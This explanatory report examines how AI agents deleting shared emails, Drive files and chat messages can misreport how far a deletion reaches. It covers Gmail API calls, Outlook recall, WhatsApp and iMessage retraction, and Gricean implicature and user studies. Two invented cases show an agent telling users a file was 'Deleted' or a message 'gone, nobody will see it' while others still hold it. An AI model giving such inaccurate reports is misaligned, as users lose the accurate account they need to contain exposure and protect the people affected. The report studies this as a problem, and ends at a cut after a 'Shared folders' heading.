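# AI agents that misreport how far a deletion reaches in shared messages and files

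## How AI agents delete messages and files for a user

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that acts for a user by calling software tools. People connect agents to their mail, chat and file storage, and ask them to do ordinary jobs such as deleting messages and files. Deletion is less simple for a shared object, a message or file that more than one person can open or has a copy of, because the agent may remove it for the user but leave it visible to everyone else. The agent's report to the user afterwards can be a misreport, meaning that it gives the user a false picture of what an action did, whether or not anyone intended it.

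In case A, the first of two invented cases, a user asks an agent to delete a spreadsheet of supplier prices. A colleague owns the file, and the user and four other people can edit it. The agent removes the spreadsheet from the user's own list of files and reports, "Deleted." The next morning, the colleague and the four others can still open it.

In case B, a user has posted a message about a job applicant's health to a group chat of ten people and asks the agent to get rid of it. The agent retracts the message, which removes it from the conversation for all ten, but three members have already read it. The agent reports, "It's gone, nobody will see it."

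In both cases, the tool the agent called worked as designed and returned no error, but the agent then misreported how far the deletion reached. In case A, five people can still read the prices. In case B, the message is gone from the chat, but three people know about the applicant's health.

### From the instruction to the report

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs tools to act on a mailbox. Google's *MCP Reference* describes a tool as a function that a language model or AI application can use "to perform an action in the real world". A separate program gives the model a list of available tools, sends any call the model writes to the service, and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model writes a reply to the user instead of another call.

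Gmail is a convenient example because Google documents the Gmail API, a set of commands that lets programs do over the network much of what a person does by clicking. For agents, Google adds a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside services. The server connects the agent to the mailbox and translates Gmail's responses into a form the AI application can handle. According to Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, applications such as Claude and Google's own Antigravity can connect to it and have the same permissions as the user. Google runs similar servers for Drive, its file storage service, and for Chat, its messaging service.

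Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the email in which she sent the project team the salary table. The word "delete" could mean that she wants a tidier mailbox or that she wants the team not to have the table.

The agent has to find an email before it can act on it. It uses a tool called search_threads, which lists conversations from the signed-in user's account, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*. Each entry includes an identifier and message details such as the subject, sender and recipients. The agent then has the identifier it needs for the next call and evidence that other people received the email.

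The model then chooses a tool by comparing the instruction with the names and descriptions of the tools it has. In Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, for instance, the description of the labelling tool, label_thread, directs the agent to trash_thread for moving a conversation to the trash. Google lists trash_message and trash_thread among the server's tools, along with two that reverse them, but no tool for permanently deleting a message or taking it back from its recipients. An agent told to delete a message therefore has to use the closest available tool, trash_message.

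Google's servers can prompt the user to confirm a sensitive action before the agent carries it out. Google's examples include sending emails and trashing files. The user's and administrator's policies determine whether the prompt appears. Google also attaches hints to its tools, such as whether a tool can destroy anything, and notes that AI applications can use these hints to determine when to request confirmation, although most applications treat them as untrusted.

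The call is a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and its arguments, in this case the email's identifier. It has no place for the user's purpose. Even if she told the agent that she wanted the team to lose access to the salary table, Gmail receives only a request to move one message.

Gmail's response reaches the agent as a tool result, which is the output that software returns after a call, such as "ok", a record or an error. The model reads the result and writes the sentence the user sees.

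An agent has less information to work from when it reports a deletion than when it reports something it looked up. Google suggests testing the Gmail connection by asking what a person called Ariel wrote in her last email. The agent finds the conversation, retrieves its text and summarises it, so the substance of the answer comes from the tool result. After a deletion, the tool result contains very little. The model must describe what happened from the user's instruction, the tool's name and a sign that the call went through. Because the user wrote "delete", "deleted" is the easiest word to use, even though the tool that ran was trash_message.

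### What Gmail's trash and delete calls do

The Gmail API offers developers more operations than the agent server does, including permanent deletion. A developer who builds an agent's tools directly on the API can give the agent either kind of call.

According to Google's *Method* page for trashing a message, the Gmail API call moves the message to the trash and returns a Message, the API's record of an email. Google's *Gmail API overview* lists TRASH as a system label, alongside INBOX and SPAM. A message in the trash is still in the mailbox under a different label, and another call can take it out of the trash. Google's *Method* page for threads describes a similar call that moves every message in a conversation to the trash at once.

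The Gmail API can move a message to the trash or delete it permanently. Google's *Method* page for permanent deletion warns that it is immediate and cannot be undone, and recommends the trash instead. A successful permanent deletion returns an empty JSON object (`{}`). Permanent deletion also requires the broadest permission that Gmail grants to applications, which Google asks developers to request only if their application has to bypass the trash. The narrower permissions that Google lists for setting up its agent server do not include it. An agent connected with those permissions can move messages to the trash but cannot delete them permanently, even if the user asks.

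Another call deletes many messages at once, and its reply is the least informative. According to Google's *Method* page for bulk deletion, the call gives no guarantee that the messages "were not already deleted or even existed at all". If it succeeds, the reply is empty, so an agent that sends a list of identifiers cannot tell from the reply whether there was any message to delete.

| Call | Effect on the mailbox | Reply on success | Way back |
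|---|---|---|---|
| Trash a message | Moves one message to the trash | The message record | Untrash call |
| Trash a thread | Moves a conversation and all its messages to the trash | The thread record | Untrash call |
| Delete a message | Removes one message at once | An empty JSON object | None |
| Delete in bulk | Removes many messages by identifier | Nothing | None listed |

All four calls act on the user's own mailbox. Google's descriptions of them don't mention that recipients keep their copies, but the design of the calls makes this almost certain. Each call specifies one user (by email address or the word "me"), an action, and the IDs of messages in that user's mailbox. There is no field for a recipient. The permission for permanent deletion likewise covers "all your email", meaning the mail of the person who grants it.

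Google's full list of Gmail API calls includes one for sending a message to everyone in its To, Cc and Bcc lines, but none for recalling it. A message also cannot be changed after it is created, so an agent could not blank out the salary table in the team's inboxes by editing the original.

Gmail lets a user appoint a delegate, such as an assistant, who can read, send and delete mail in the user's account. Moving a message to the trash in that account moves it for both the user and the delegate, but doesn't affect other recipients' copies.

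The team can still read the salary table whether the agent moves the user's copy of the email to trash or permanently deletes it. In Google's description, "permanently" refers to how long the deletion lasts, not how many people it affects. Permanent deletion can even leave the user worse off, because she loses her own list of the email's recipients, the easiest record of whom to ask to delete their copies.

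### Owners, recipients and copies

When someone emails six people, each recipient gets a separate copy in their own mailbox, and the sender keeps one too. The sender can't control what recipients do with their copies. A recipient can forward the message, which creates another copy for someone the sender may not know. Gmail users can also set filters that automatically forward incoming mail to another address.

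Shared files usually work differently. The service stores one file, and several people have permission to open it. The file belongs to the owner's account, and the owner normally decides who else may use it. An editor may change the contents but typically has less power than the owner to delete the file for other people. Details vary by service. In case A the user is an editor, so removing the spreadsheet from her list had no effect on the colleague who owns it.

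People often share a file by sending a link, which opens the file where it is stored but contains none of its contents. If the owner deletes the file or withdraws permission, the link stops working for those who lost access, even if they still have the email it came in. A download is a copy, and it stays on the computer of the person who downloaded it after the original is deleted. An agent that deletes the original may therefore disable every link to it but leave every downloaded copy in place.

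Services also tend to move a deleted object to the trash, where someone can restore it, before destroying it. Gmail's trash belongs to one mailbox, as the calls above show, but the trash of a shared file store may hold the only stored copy of a file that several people use.

Case A is an instance of hiding, which means removing an object from one person's view while others can still see it. Hiding is useful when, for example, someone has left a project and wants its files out of the way without taking them from anyone else. It becomes a problem when the user wanted the file gone for everyone and the agent's wording suggests that it is.

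Case B is a retraction, an attempt to remove a sent message from its recipients' accounts or devices. Unlike hiding, it can affect other people's copies. It may not remove every copy, because the sender's service can remove only what it controls, and a group member may have copied the text elsewhere before the retraction arrived. Chat services commonly offer retraction, but the Gmail API's list of calls does not include it.

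Exposure means that someone has already seen the content, as three members of the group in case B had. It differs from having a copy. A recipient may have an email for weeks without opening it, and retracting it during that time would still keep its contents from them. Another may read a message once, keep no copy, and remember it. The reach of a deletion is which copies it makes unavailable, and to whom. Even a deletion that destroys every copy cannot undo exposure.

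### The sentence the user reads

People delegate tasks to avoid doing or watching them, so a user who asks an agent to delete an email will often not check the mailbox afterwards. The tool call and its result are in a log, but she may never look at it. If she does not check either one, she knows only what the agent tells her about the deletion. An approval prompt cannot tell her what was deleted, because it appears before the action and can show only what the agent intends to do.

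Google advises users to review all the actions that an AI application takes for them. This can help them catch an agent that trashes the wrong email, but it helps much less with shared objects, because the obvious place to look is the user's own account. The user in case A would find no spreadsheet in her list of files, the user in case B would find no message in the chat, and the sender of the salary table would find the email gone from her sent mail. All of them would take this as confirmation, since a user's account looks the same to her whether or not other people still have the content.

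The agent's report also determines what the user does next. If she knows the spreadsheet is still open to five people, she can ask its owner to delete it or restrict access. If she knows three colleagues read the message about the applicant, she can ask them not to repeat it. A sender who learns at once that the team still has the salary table can write to them before everyone has opened the email. If the agent says "deleted" or "it's gone", the user has no reason to do any of this, and the people who still have the content can keep reading and forwarding it.

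## How far a deletion reaches

Working out how far a deletion reached requires a list of every copy of the content and who can open each one, and a list of the people who have already seen it. A deletion can shorten only the first list.

### Copies, people and exposure

Here, a copy is anything from which a person can read the content, such as a stored file, a download, an attachment or a message in a mailbox. H(c) is the set of people who can open a copy c. In case A, the only copy is the colleague's spreadsheet, and H(c) has six members: the colleague, the user and the four other editors.

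A deletion changes these sets. Its reach is the set of pairs, each made up of a copy and a person, where the person could open the copy before the deletion and cannot open it afterwards:

reach = { (c, p) : p is in H(c) before, and p is not in H(c) after }

The definition uses pairs of a person and a copy because a deletion can take a copy away from one person and leave it with another. Hiding is the smallest case because its pairs can include only the user who asked for it. In this report, a deletion "reaches" a copy if it leaves nobody able to open that copy.

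E is the set of people who have seen the content. It can grow after a deletion, because someone new may open a surviving copy.

A user who cares about secrecy will want to know whom the deletion kept the content from. These are the people outside E who could open a copy before the deletion and cannot open any copy now. In case B, the retraction removed the message for all ten members of the chat, but the user had written it and three others had read it, so the retraction kept the content from six people.

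### Four copies of one spreadsheet

Case A gets harder once people have made copies of the spreadsheet. Suppose Ines owns it in Google Drive, and the four other editors are Ben, Carla, Dev and Ewa. Ben has made a duplicate in his own Drive to try out some figures, and Carla has downloaded the file to her laptop. Dev has emailed it as an attachment to Farid, an accountant outside the company, and has since cleared his sent mail. Ewa has never opened the spreadsheet, and Farid has not yet looked at the attachment.

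| Copy | Who can open it at first | After the user removes the file | After Ines deletes it permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original in Ines's Drive | Ines, the user, Ben, Carla, Dev, Ewa | Ines, Ben, Carla, Dev and Ewa still can | Nobody |
| Ben's duplicate | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Carla's download | Carla | Carla | Carla |
| Farid's attachment | Farid | Farid | Farid |

The set E has five members at the start: Ines, the user, Ben, Carla and Dev.

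The user's removal deletes none of the four copies. It only takes an entry off her own list of files, so the prices are as widely available as before.

Ines's permanent deletion removes one copy, the original, and six people lose access to it, but it does much less to keep the prices secret. Ben and Carla can still read them in their own copies. Ines, Dev and the user have no copy left, but they have seen the figures. The deletion kept the prices only from Ewa. If Farid opens his email the next morning, E rises to six.

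Deleting the other copies would take three more people. Ben controls his duplicate, Carla the copy on her laptop, and Farid the one in his mailbox. Ines cannot delete any of these herself and can only ask them to do it.

### Permanence and authority

A deletion is permanent if nobody can restore what it removed. Permanence is separate from reach, as Gmail's permanent deletion showed. For example, Ines could withdraw everyone else's permission to open the spreadsheet. Five people would lose access at once, but she could give it back a minute later.

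Button labels often confuse how permanent a deletion is with how far it reaches. Google Drive's "Delete forever" label suggests that the deletion is permanent, yet Google tells users that they may be able to recover files deleted this way. The deletion does reach everyone the file was shared with, since they all lose access to it.

Authority is whether the service allows this user to remove the object for other people. The user in case A has none, because the file belongs to Ines. In group chats, authority can depend on a setting the user has never looked at. According to Microsoft's *How do I delete messages in GroupMe?*, the owners and admins of a group in GroupMe, a group-messaging app, choose one of three modes. In the first, authors can delete their own messages and admins can delete any message. In the second, only admins can delete messages, and in the third, nobody can. An agent asked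 to delete the same user's message from two groups might therefore be able to delete it from only one.

A user may have the right to delete her message for everyone and still fail to do so. A recipient's phone may run old software, someone may have saved a copy elsewhere, or the user may press the button that deletes the message only for herself.

### Google Drive

Google Drive labels the delete option according to who owns the file. An owner who right-clicks a file sees "Move to Trash". Anyone else sees "Remove" because, as Google explains, they can't delete the file and can only take it out of their own Drive. Other people keep their access, even if the person who removed the file then empties their trash.

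An owner deletes a Drive file in two stages. She first moves it to the trash, where she can restore it for 30 days and everyone she shared it with can still open it. After 30 days, Drive deletes the file permanently and they all lose access. To delete it sooner, she has to choose "Delete forever" in the trash. An agent that only moves an owner's file to the trash has not yet affected anyone else's access.

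Stony Brook University's *Recovering Deleted Files from Google Drive and Restoring Previous Versions* suggests that an owner who has put a shared document in the trash consider transferring it to someone else before the 30 days run out, so that collaborators don't lose it. An agent can also underestimate how far a deletion reaches. If it clears out an owner's Drive because she asked for a tidier one, it may destroy the only stored copy of a file that a whole team uses.

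A user can also have surviving copies of her own. Google's desktop program mirrors or streams Drive files to a computer, and a file she puts in the trash in one place goes to the trash everywhere. But if she deletes a picture on her computer that the program has backed up to Google Photos, the uploaded copy stays there, because changes do not carry over. An agent that deletes a photograph from her folder may therefore leave a copy in her own account.

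### Outlook and Gmail

A sender can take an email back only if a service will delete from other people's mailboxes on her behalf. Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, offers this under the name "Recall Message" to people with work or school accounts. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* sets out the steps:

1. The sender opens the sent email and chooses to recall it.
2. Outlook sends a special recall message to the same recipients.
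3. Exchange Online, the service that stores the mailboxes, intercepts that message before delivery.
4. The service tries to hard-delete the original from each recipient's mailbox, which means removing it outright. It keeps trying for up to 24 hours.
5. The sender receives a link to a report on the outcome.

Recall is close to the reverse of hiding. The recipients lose the message, while the sender still has it among her sent items.

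On its help page for Outlook users, Microsoft limits recall to messages that the recipient hasn't opened. But on its page for administrators, it tells them that recall covers read messages by default and that the "unread only" wording in Outlook's dialog box is out of date. The administrators' page is the better guide to the current service because it describes the setting that controls whether recall covers read messages. The unread-only limit still applies in some organisations, since an administrator can exclude read messages or switch back to the older version of recall.

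Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023), a post by the engineers who run the service, reports an average success rate above 90% for the new recall, against 40% for the old one (or about 50%, in another passage). They measured the new version on Microsoft's own employees over several months. Other organisations may do worse, particularly those that keep some mailboxes on their own servers, where recall does not work. A recall counts as a success if the message is removed from the mailbox, even if the recipient has read it. The engineers attribute part of the improvement to the new version's ability to remove read messages, so some of the added successes involve content the recipient had already seen.

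Recall does not reach copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule. It does reach messages that forward automatically to another mailbox in the same organisation, but not those that forward outside it. If the organisation has placed a mailbox on legal hold, meaning that it must preserve the contents for possible litigation, the recalled message still appears in eDiscovery, the search tool lawyers and investigators use.

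According to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024), a sender can recall a message for up to 365 days after sending it, unless an administrator sets a different limit, from five minutes to ten years. By default, recipients are not told about a recall. Microsoft added optional notices because people were confused when they could no longer find a message they remembered reading.

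Until 2026, Exchange Online users could recall messages only within their own organisation. According to Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026), an organisation can now let named outside organisations recall messages from its users' mailboxes. The feature is off by default, and recalls from organisations that have not been named fail. Microsoft planned to finish introducing it by early September 2026, and Microsoft (2026) listed it as "Rolling out" on 18 August. The recipient's administrator controls the list of permitted organisations, and the sender and her agent do not, so a sender who emails two partner companies may be able to recall the message from only one of them.

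Gmail cannot recall a message after sending it. The "Undo" button that appears after the user clicks "Send" works only while Gmail is still holding the message back. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* describes this as unsending or retracting the email, but the setting's name, "send cancellation period", is more exact. The period can be 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Outlook.com, Microsoft's service for personal accounts, has a similar delay of up to 30 seconds and no recall.

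When a user cancels an email in time, no recipient has a copy, so the deletion has nothing to reach. Of the operations in this section, only this one ensures that no recipient ever sees the content. It is also the one an agent is least likely to be able to use, because people usually ask for help with a misdirected email minutes or hours after sending it. According to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, the university's Gmail users have no other way to recall an email once the few seconds for canceling have passed.

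### WhatsApp and iMessage

WhatsApp offers two deletion options in the same menu. "Delete for me" removes a message from the user's own chat, and everyone else keeps it. "Delete for everyone" is a retraction. According to WhatsApp's help text from the feature's launch, reproduced by BetaNews (2017), it replaces the message in each recipient's chat with the words "This message was deleted", so recipients can no longer read the message there but can tell that one was sent.

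When WhatsApp introduced deleting a message for everyone in 2017, the sender had seven minutes to do it. The limit later rose to a little over an hour, and in August 2022 to two days and 12 hours, as Tom's Guide reported in *WhatsApp now lets you delete messages two days after sending them* (2022). The consumer organisation Which? gives the current limit as up to two days, and says a group's admin can delete messages that other members sent.

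A longer time limit lets senders retract more messages, but more people will have read a message by the time the sender retracts it. A sender who had to act within seven minutes often retracted the message before at least some people had read it. After two days, most members of an active group will already have read the message, so retracting it will keep the content from few of them.

Business Insider India's *WhatsApp ‘Delete for everyone’* reports that, according to WhatsApp, the sender and the recipient must both have the latest version of the app to delete a message for everyone. In a group, one member who hasn't updated may keep a message that all the others have lost. WhatsApp's support article, quoted by MacRumors (2017), also warned that recipients may see a message before the sender deletes it "or if deletion was not successful".

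Photographs and videos are a further problem because a phone can save them outside WhatsApp. The security company Bitdefender reported researcher Shitesh Sachan's finding that on iPhones with the "Save to Camera Roll" setting on, "Delete for everyone" removed a picture from the chat but left it among the owner's photos. On Android phones with the same setting, it removed the saved picture too. The report is several years old and the apps may have changed since, but it shows that a single retraction can reach further on some phones in a group than on others. If the message in case B had been a photograph of the applicant's medical letter, some members might have kept it without doing anything.

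Deleting a message only for oneself can make it harder to delete it for everyone later. A user who presses "Delete for me" by mistake sees a brief "Undo" prompt, and Technipages advises using it to restore the message before choosing "Delete for everyone". Once the prompt disappears, she can no longer select the message in her own chat. An agent that hides a message the user wanted retracted may therefore leave her worse off than if it had done nothing.

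Apple's iMessage has a similar pair of commands. "Undo Send" is available for two minutes after sending. According to Apple, it removes the message from the recipient's device and leaves a note in both people's transcripts that the sender unsent it. Engadget's *How to unsend a message on an iPhone* points out that "Delete", in the same menu, removes only the user's own copy.

Apple's command for retracting a message also requires everyone in the conversation to have iOS 16, the 2022 version of the iPhone's operating system, or the matching release for other Apple devices. If the recipient has older software, the command only hides the message from the sender and leaves it on the recipient's device, according to MacRumors' *iOS 16*. Apple does warn the sender that the recipient may still see the original.

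### The buttons compared

The table covers what each button does when it works as intended, and leaves out exposure, which no button changes.

| Service and label | Whose copies go | What survives | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, "Remove" (not the owner) | Nobody's; the file leaves the user's own Drive | The original, open to everyone else | None listed |
| Drive, "Move to Trash" (owner) | Nobody's, for up to 30 days | The original, open to everyone who shares it | Restorable for 30 days |
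| Drive, "Delete forever" (owner) | The original, for everyone | Duplicates, downloads, attachments | None listed |
| Outlook, "Recall Message" | Recipients in the same organisation, or in one that allows it | The sender's copy, manual forwards, mail on legal hold | 365 days by default |
| Gmail, "Undo" | Nobody's; Gmail has not sent the message yet | Nothing in recipients' mailboxes | 5 to 30 seconds |
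| WhatsApp, "Delete for me" | The user's | Everyone else's | None listed |
| WhatsApp, "Delete for everyone" | Everyone's in the chat, with the latest app | A placeholder, saved photos on some iPhones | About two days |
| iMessage, "Delete" | The user's | Everyone else's | None listed |
| iMessage, "Undo Send" | The sender's and the recipient's | A note in both transcripts, the message on older devices | 2 minutes |

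A button's label is a poor guide to how far a deletion reaches. "Delete" in iMessage removes only the user's own copy of a message, while "Delete forever" in Drive ends access to a file for everyone who shares it. "Undo" in Gmail stops an email before it is sent, but "Undo Send" in iMessage removes a message that has already arrived.

### Hard cases for the definition

**A file in the trash that others can still open.** Suppose Ines moves the spreadsheet to her trash on 1 June. That day, the deletion reaches no one, because all the other editors can still open the file. If she leaves it there, it becomes unavailable to all of them on 1 July. Any statement about reach therefore needs to include a time. The delay also affects secrecy, because Ewa has a month to open the file for the first time. If Ines restores the file on 20 June, the deletion will never have reached anyone.

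**A dead link to a live file.** Ines could instead stop sharing the spreadsheet by link. People who relied on the link would lose access and count towards the reach, even though she had deleted nothing. Anyone she had also given permission by name could still open the file, so a link that no longer works for one person is weak evidence that the file has gone. An agent is more likely to make a mistake in the reverse case. A user who posted a Drive link in a group chat may ask an agent to delete "the file I posted". Retracting the message removes the link from the conversation but leaves the file in Drive with the same permissions, and a member who saved the link or has the file open can still use it.

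Many organisations keep backups that ordinary users never see. According to Microsoft (2026), an administrator of Microsoft 365 Backup can now set how far back the organisation can recover data, from three months to two years, where the period used to be fixed at one year. A backup affects whether a deletion is permanent because it makes restoring possible. It is also a copy, and the definition treats it as one whose H(c) contains only the administrators. When an owner permanently deletes a file from such an organisation's storage, her colleagues lose access but the administrators keep it. If an administrator restores the file to where it was, the colleagues may regain access too. The backup hardly matters to a user who wants a draft out of her team's way, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to be rid of a medical record.

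An agent might try to remove a sentence from a message by editing it. In iMessage, a sender can edit a message up to five times within 15 minutes. However, Apple's *How to edit messages on your iPhone* notes that anyone in the conversation can tap "Edited" to read the earlier versions. An edit may be enough to correct a spelling mistake, but it doesn't hide a secret, because everyone who could read the old sentence still can.

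When a recipient replies to an email and his mail program includes the original text below his reply, the reply is a new message with its own identifier, and it belongs to him. Deleting the original by its identifier, as the Gmail calls do, leaves the quoted text in place. Outlook's recall looks for the original message and, by design, does not search recipients' sent items. The definition therefore treats anything from which a person can read the content as a copy, including a screenshot, whichever message or file it is in.

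A summary is harder to classify. Suppose Carla had written to a friend, "Our main supplier charges us about 12 euros a unit," giving one of the several hundred figures in the spreadsheet. An agent cannot tell whether that sentence counts as a copy without knowing why the user wanted the spreadsheet deleted. It is as much a copy as Carla's download if the reason was that this price was confidential, but not if the user was only removing an outdated spreadsheet.

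## What people take "deleted" to mean

The user's reason for deleting something also affects how she understands the agent's report. Suppose the user who emailed the salary table has told her agent that she doesn't want the project team to have it. The agent permanently deletes the email from her mailbox and reports, "I deleted the email." That is true of her own copy, but she will probably conclude that the team no longer has the table, which the agent never said.

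### Literal and implied meaning

The philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the best-known account of how listeners draw such conclusions. According to Grice, people in a conversation normally expect each other to cooperate by giving as much information as the exchange calls for, having evidence for it, being relevant and being clear. A listener who assumes that the speaker is meeting these expectations can work out things the speaker meant but did not say. Grice called this implied meaning a conversational implicature.

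One of his examples is a driver who has run out of petrol. A passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner, and the driver concludes that it is open and has petrol to sell. The passer-by hasn't said either, but he would have had no reason to mention the garage if he knew it was closed.

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself, which gives a rough test for separating what "I deleted the email" literally means from what it implies. The agent would contradict itself if it added "but it's still in your inbox", so removal from the user's inbox is part of the literal meaning. It could add "but the team still has it" without contradiction, so the user's belief that the team no longer had the email rested on an implicature.

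Her reasoning might go like this:

1. I told the agent that I don't want the team to have the salary table.
2. I can expect its report to cover whatever matters for that.
3. If the team still had the table, that would matter more than anything else, and the agent could tell me in a few words.
4. The agent told me about the deletion and mentioned no limit.
5. So the team no longer has the table.

People seldom go through these steps consciously, but Grice required only that a listener could reconstruct them. The user's conclusion is narrower than "gone everywhere" because it concerns only the people she was worried about. Her belief about the team could be true even if an administrator's backup still holds the email.

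People may also take "deleted" to mean that nobody has seen the message. In case B, the agent reported, "It's gone, nobody will see it," after three members of the group had read the message. This was literally a statement about the future, but the user was worried about people learning of the applicant's health. She would expect the agent to tell her if anyone had already read the message, so she is likely to conclude that nobody has.

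The five steps also depend on an unstated assumption, that the agent would know if the team still had the email. In another of Grice's examples, a man planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the South of France." He concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town. Likewise, a user who realises that her agent can see only her own mailbox might conclude that it doesn't mention the team because it doesn't know whether they still have the email. But she can't see which tools the agent has, and "I deleted the email" sounds like a report of a finished job.

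Grice was writing about people, but a user who expects an agent to mention a serious limit will draw the same conclusion from its silence as she would from a human assistant's. Her conclusion doesn't depend on whether a language model can mean anything by leaving something out, which philosophers may doubt.

### When users want other people to lose access

The argument assumes that the user wants particular people to lose access and thinks the agent knows this. Many deletions have no such purpose. For *If I press delete, it's gone* (2018), Murillo, Kramm and colleagues interviewed 22 people in Germany about deleting emails and social media posts. Ten deleted emails because they no longer needed them, ten because they had too many or were short of space, six to tidy the inbox and six to get rid of spam. Nobody gave embarrassment as a reason for deleting emails, though four people did for social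 media posts. To a user who wants a tidier inbox, "deleted" implies only that the inbox is tidier, so the agent has told her what she needed to know.

People who delete chat messages more often have the recipient in mind. In February 2018, Schnitzler, Utz and colleagues questioned 125 people at a German university as part of an experiment, reported in *User Perception and Expectations on Deleting Instant Messages*. Forty-two gave usable reasons for deleting messages. The most common, in 17 answers, was to correct or reword something. Others had sent a message they thought inappropriate (8) or regretted (7), or had sent it to the wrong person (6). Even someone fixing a typo would usually like the recipient to see only the corrected version. Of the 125 participants, 54 preferred a deletion to remove the message from both devices, 51 wanted to choose each time, and only 12 preferred it to affect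 their own device alone.

Warner, Lascau and colleagues (2021) also found in *Oops* that people who delete messages mainly want to spare the recipient confusion. That requires the deletion to reach the recipient, but it doesn't require secrecy. A sender who has corrected a meeting time won't mind if the recipient saw the wrong time first, as long as he now has the right one.

*I feel stupid I can't delete* (Ramokapane, Rashid and Such, 2017) reports interviews with 26 people who used cloud storage. Some deleted files for privacy, others to free up space or follow a workplace policy. *What Users Want From Cloud Deletion and the Information They Need* (Ramokapane, Such and Rashid, 2022) points out that these motives call for different kinds of deletion. Moving a file to the trash may be enough for someone who is tidying up, but someone protecting their privacy may need it removed completely.

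An agent could guess the purpose of a deletion from the content. In the 2022 study, 20 people sorted 26 kinds of data into groups of their own choosing, which the researchers then merged into three. Eighteen put a medical report among the important and sensitive items, and 19 put meme videos among the unimportant and less sensitive ones. They agreed less about business contracts, which 13 considered sensitive and seven did not, and they split evenly over a backup of WhatsApp chats. An agent could therefore reasonably guess that the user in case B wants to keep the applicant's health private. The supplier prices in case A are closer to the business contracts, so the agent would do better to ask. However, the participants were sorting by how they saw the data, and someone may delete a sensitive file only because it is out of date.

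A user who gives no reason for a deletion may still think the reason is obvious. The user in case B is unlikely to explain to an agent why a message about someone's health should not be in a group chat. If the agent misses the reason, she will interpret "it's gone" according to a purpose the agent never considered.

### The objection that "deleted" is ambiguous

"Deleted" can mean deleted for one person or for everyone. An experienced user knows this, so she should treat "I deleted it" as ambiguous and ask which one the agent means when it matters to her.

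App designers have used the word in different ways. *Exploring user perceptions of deletion in mobile instant messaging applications* (2020), a longer article on the 2018 experiment, compared 17 messaging apps and found wide differences. Most apps used "Delete" for removing a message from the sender's device, though GroupMe called this "Hide message". Instagram and Line used "Unsend" for removing it from the recipient's device too, while WeChat used "Recall" and Skype used plain "Delete". *Fight to Be Forgotten* (Gutmann and Warner, 2019) examined two popular operating systems and also found inconsistent wording for deleting and erasing, with explanations that were unclear or incomprehensible.

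The 2018 experiment tested how people coped with this. Schnitzler and colleagues recruited participants in the university's main cafeteria and randomly assigned each to one app. Facebook Messenger then removed a deleted message only from the sender's phone, while Skype removed it from both phones. WhatsApp offered both options, and 36 of the 39 people in that group chose "Delete for everyone".

Each participant sent a message from a phone that the researchers provided, saw it arrive on a second phone, and then deleted it. Before looking at the second phone again, participants answered a question about where the message had been deleted. The 2020 article gives their answers:

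| App | Where the message was actually deleted | Answered "sender's phone" | Answered "recipient's phone" | Answered "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Messenger | Sender's phone | 38 | 0 | 7 |
| Skype | Both phones | 26 | 3 | 9 |
| WhatsApp | Both phones for 36 people, the sender's for 3 | 8 | 5 | 26 |

In the two apps that offered no choice, 64 of the 83 people who answered thought they had deleted the message only from the phone they were using. This is evidence against the claim that "delete" by itself means "gone for everyone". Most of these people expected deletion to do less than participants overall said they wanted.

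The result weakens the argument from implicature less, because that argument depends on a known purpose as well as on the word. These participants had no purpose of their own, since they sent an arbitrary message, such as "hello", and deleted it because a researcher asked them to. Without a reason to want the message off the other phone, they could judge only by the button and their experience of similar apps. One Facebook participant did reason from purpose, objecting that "it contradicts the purpose of deletion if the recipient can still read the message". The user with the salary table is in that participant's position, because she has a reason to care about the other copies and has told the agent what it is.

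Ambiguity can also make the implicature stronger. People who hear an ambiguous word usually settle on the meaning that fits the conversation without considering the others. If the user has just said that she wants the team to lose access, the meaning that fits is "deleted for the team". The objection holds only if the user thinks of the other meaning when she reads the report.

Experience with phones did little to help participants understand deletion in the experiment. In the Skype group, 25 of 41 participants rated their skill with mobile devices at four or five out of five, yet only nine correctly answered that the message was gone from both phones. Participants may have had little experience of deleting messages, since 71 of all 125 said they almost never did so.

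The WhatsApp group did better, presumably because they had just chosen between two clearly labelled options. The 2020 article accepts either "sender's phone" or "both" as correct for WhatsApp, so it counts 34 of the 39 answers as correct. But only three people had chosen "Delete for me", so at least five of the eight who answered "sender's phone" had just deleted the message for everyone and were wrong, which leaves at most 29 correct answers.

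After seeing the second phone, 80% of the WhatsApp group, 71% of the Facebook group and 49% of the Skype group said the result matched their expectations. Only the gap between WhatsApp and Skype was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These percentages measure understanding less well than the answers in the table, because some people correctly predicted where the message would disappear but were surprised that the app left a notice in its place.

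### What experienced users doubt

People who know more about deletion have doubts about it, mostly about whether the company really destroys the data. Murillo and colleagues asked 22 interviewees to draw what happens after someone presses "Delete" and to talk as they drew. Four had what the researchers called a UI-Based view, in which deletion is whatever happens on the screen and takes a few seconds. One said, "If I press delete, it's gone." The other 18 had a Backend-Aware view, which included servers or "the cloud" behind the screen, though often only vaguely.

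The researchers also asked seven people who worked on data deletion at a large technology company what would be useful for ordinary users to know. The experts chose six topics, and the researchers counted how many interviewees had mentioned each one, even briefly. Eighteen interviewees had mentioned that something happens behind the interface, and 16 that deletion takes time. Only seven had mentioned backups, and only seven had mentioned that other people may still have copies of what the user deleted. One had mentioned anonymisation, and one had mentioned information that a service derives from data before the user deletes it.

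Most interviewees therefore had some reason to doubt that a deletion is immediate or permanent, but far fewer brought up whether it removes other people's copies. When they discussed why data survives, they talked about the provider's backups, the police and marketing. An agent could truthfully address doubts about permanence by reporting, "I permanently deleted the email." A user who was wondering about the provider's servers may find this reassuring and not think to ask whether the six people she sent the email to still have it.

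Interviewees understood email better than social media. Eleven of the 22 named the recipient as a place where email data is stored, compared with three for social media. Yet only seven said at any point that someone else might still have a copy of what they had deleted. Some people apparently know that a recipient has a copy but don't think of it when they think about deleting. These numbers give only a rough idea of how common this is, because the sample is small and interviewees may not have mentioned everything they knew.

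### Shared folders

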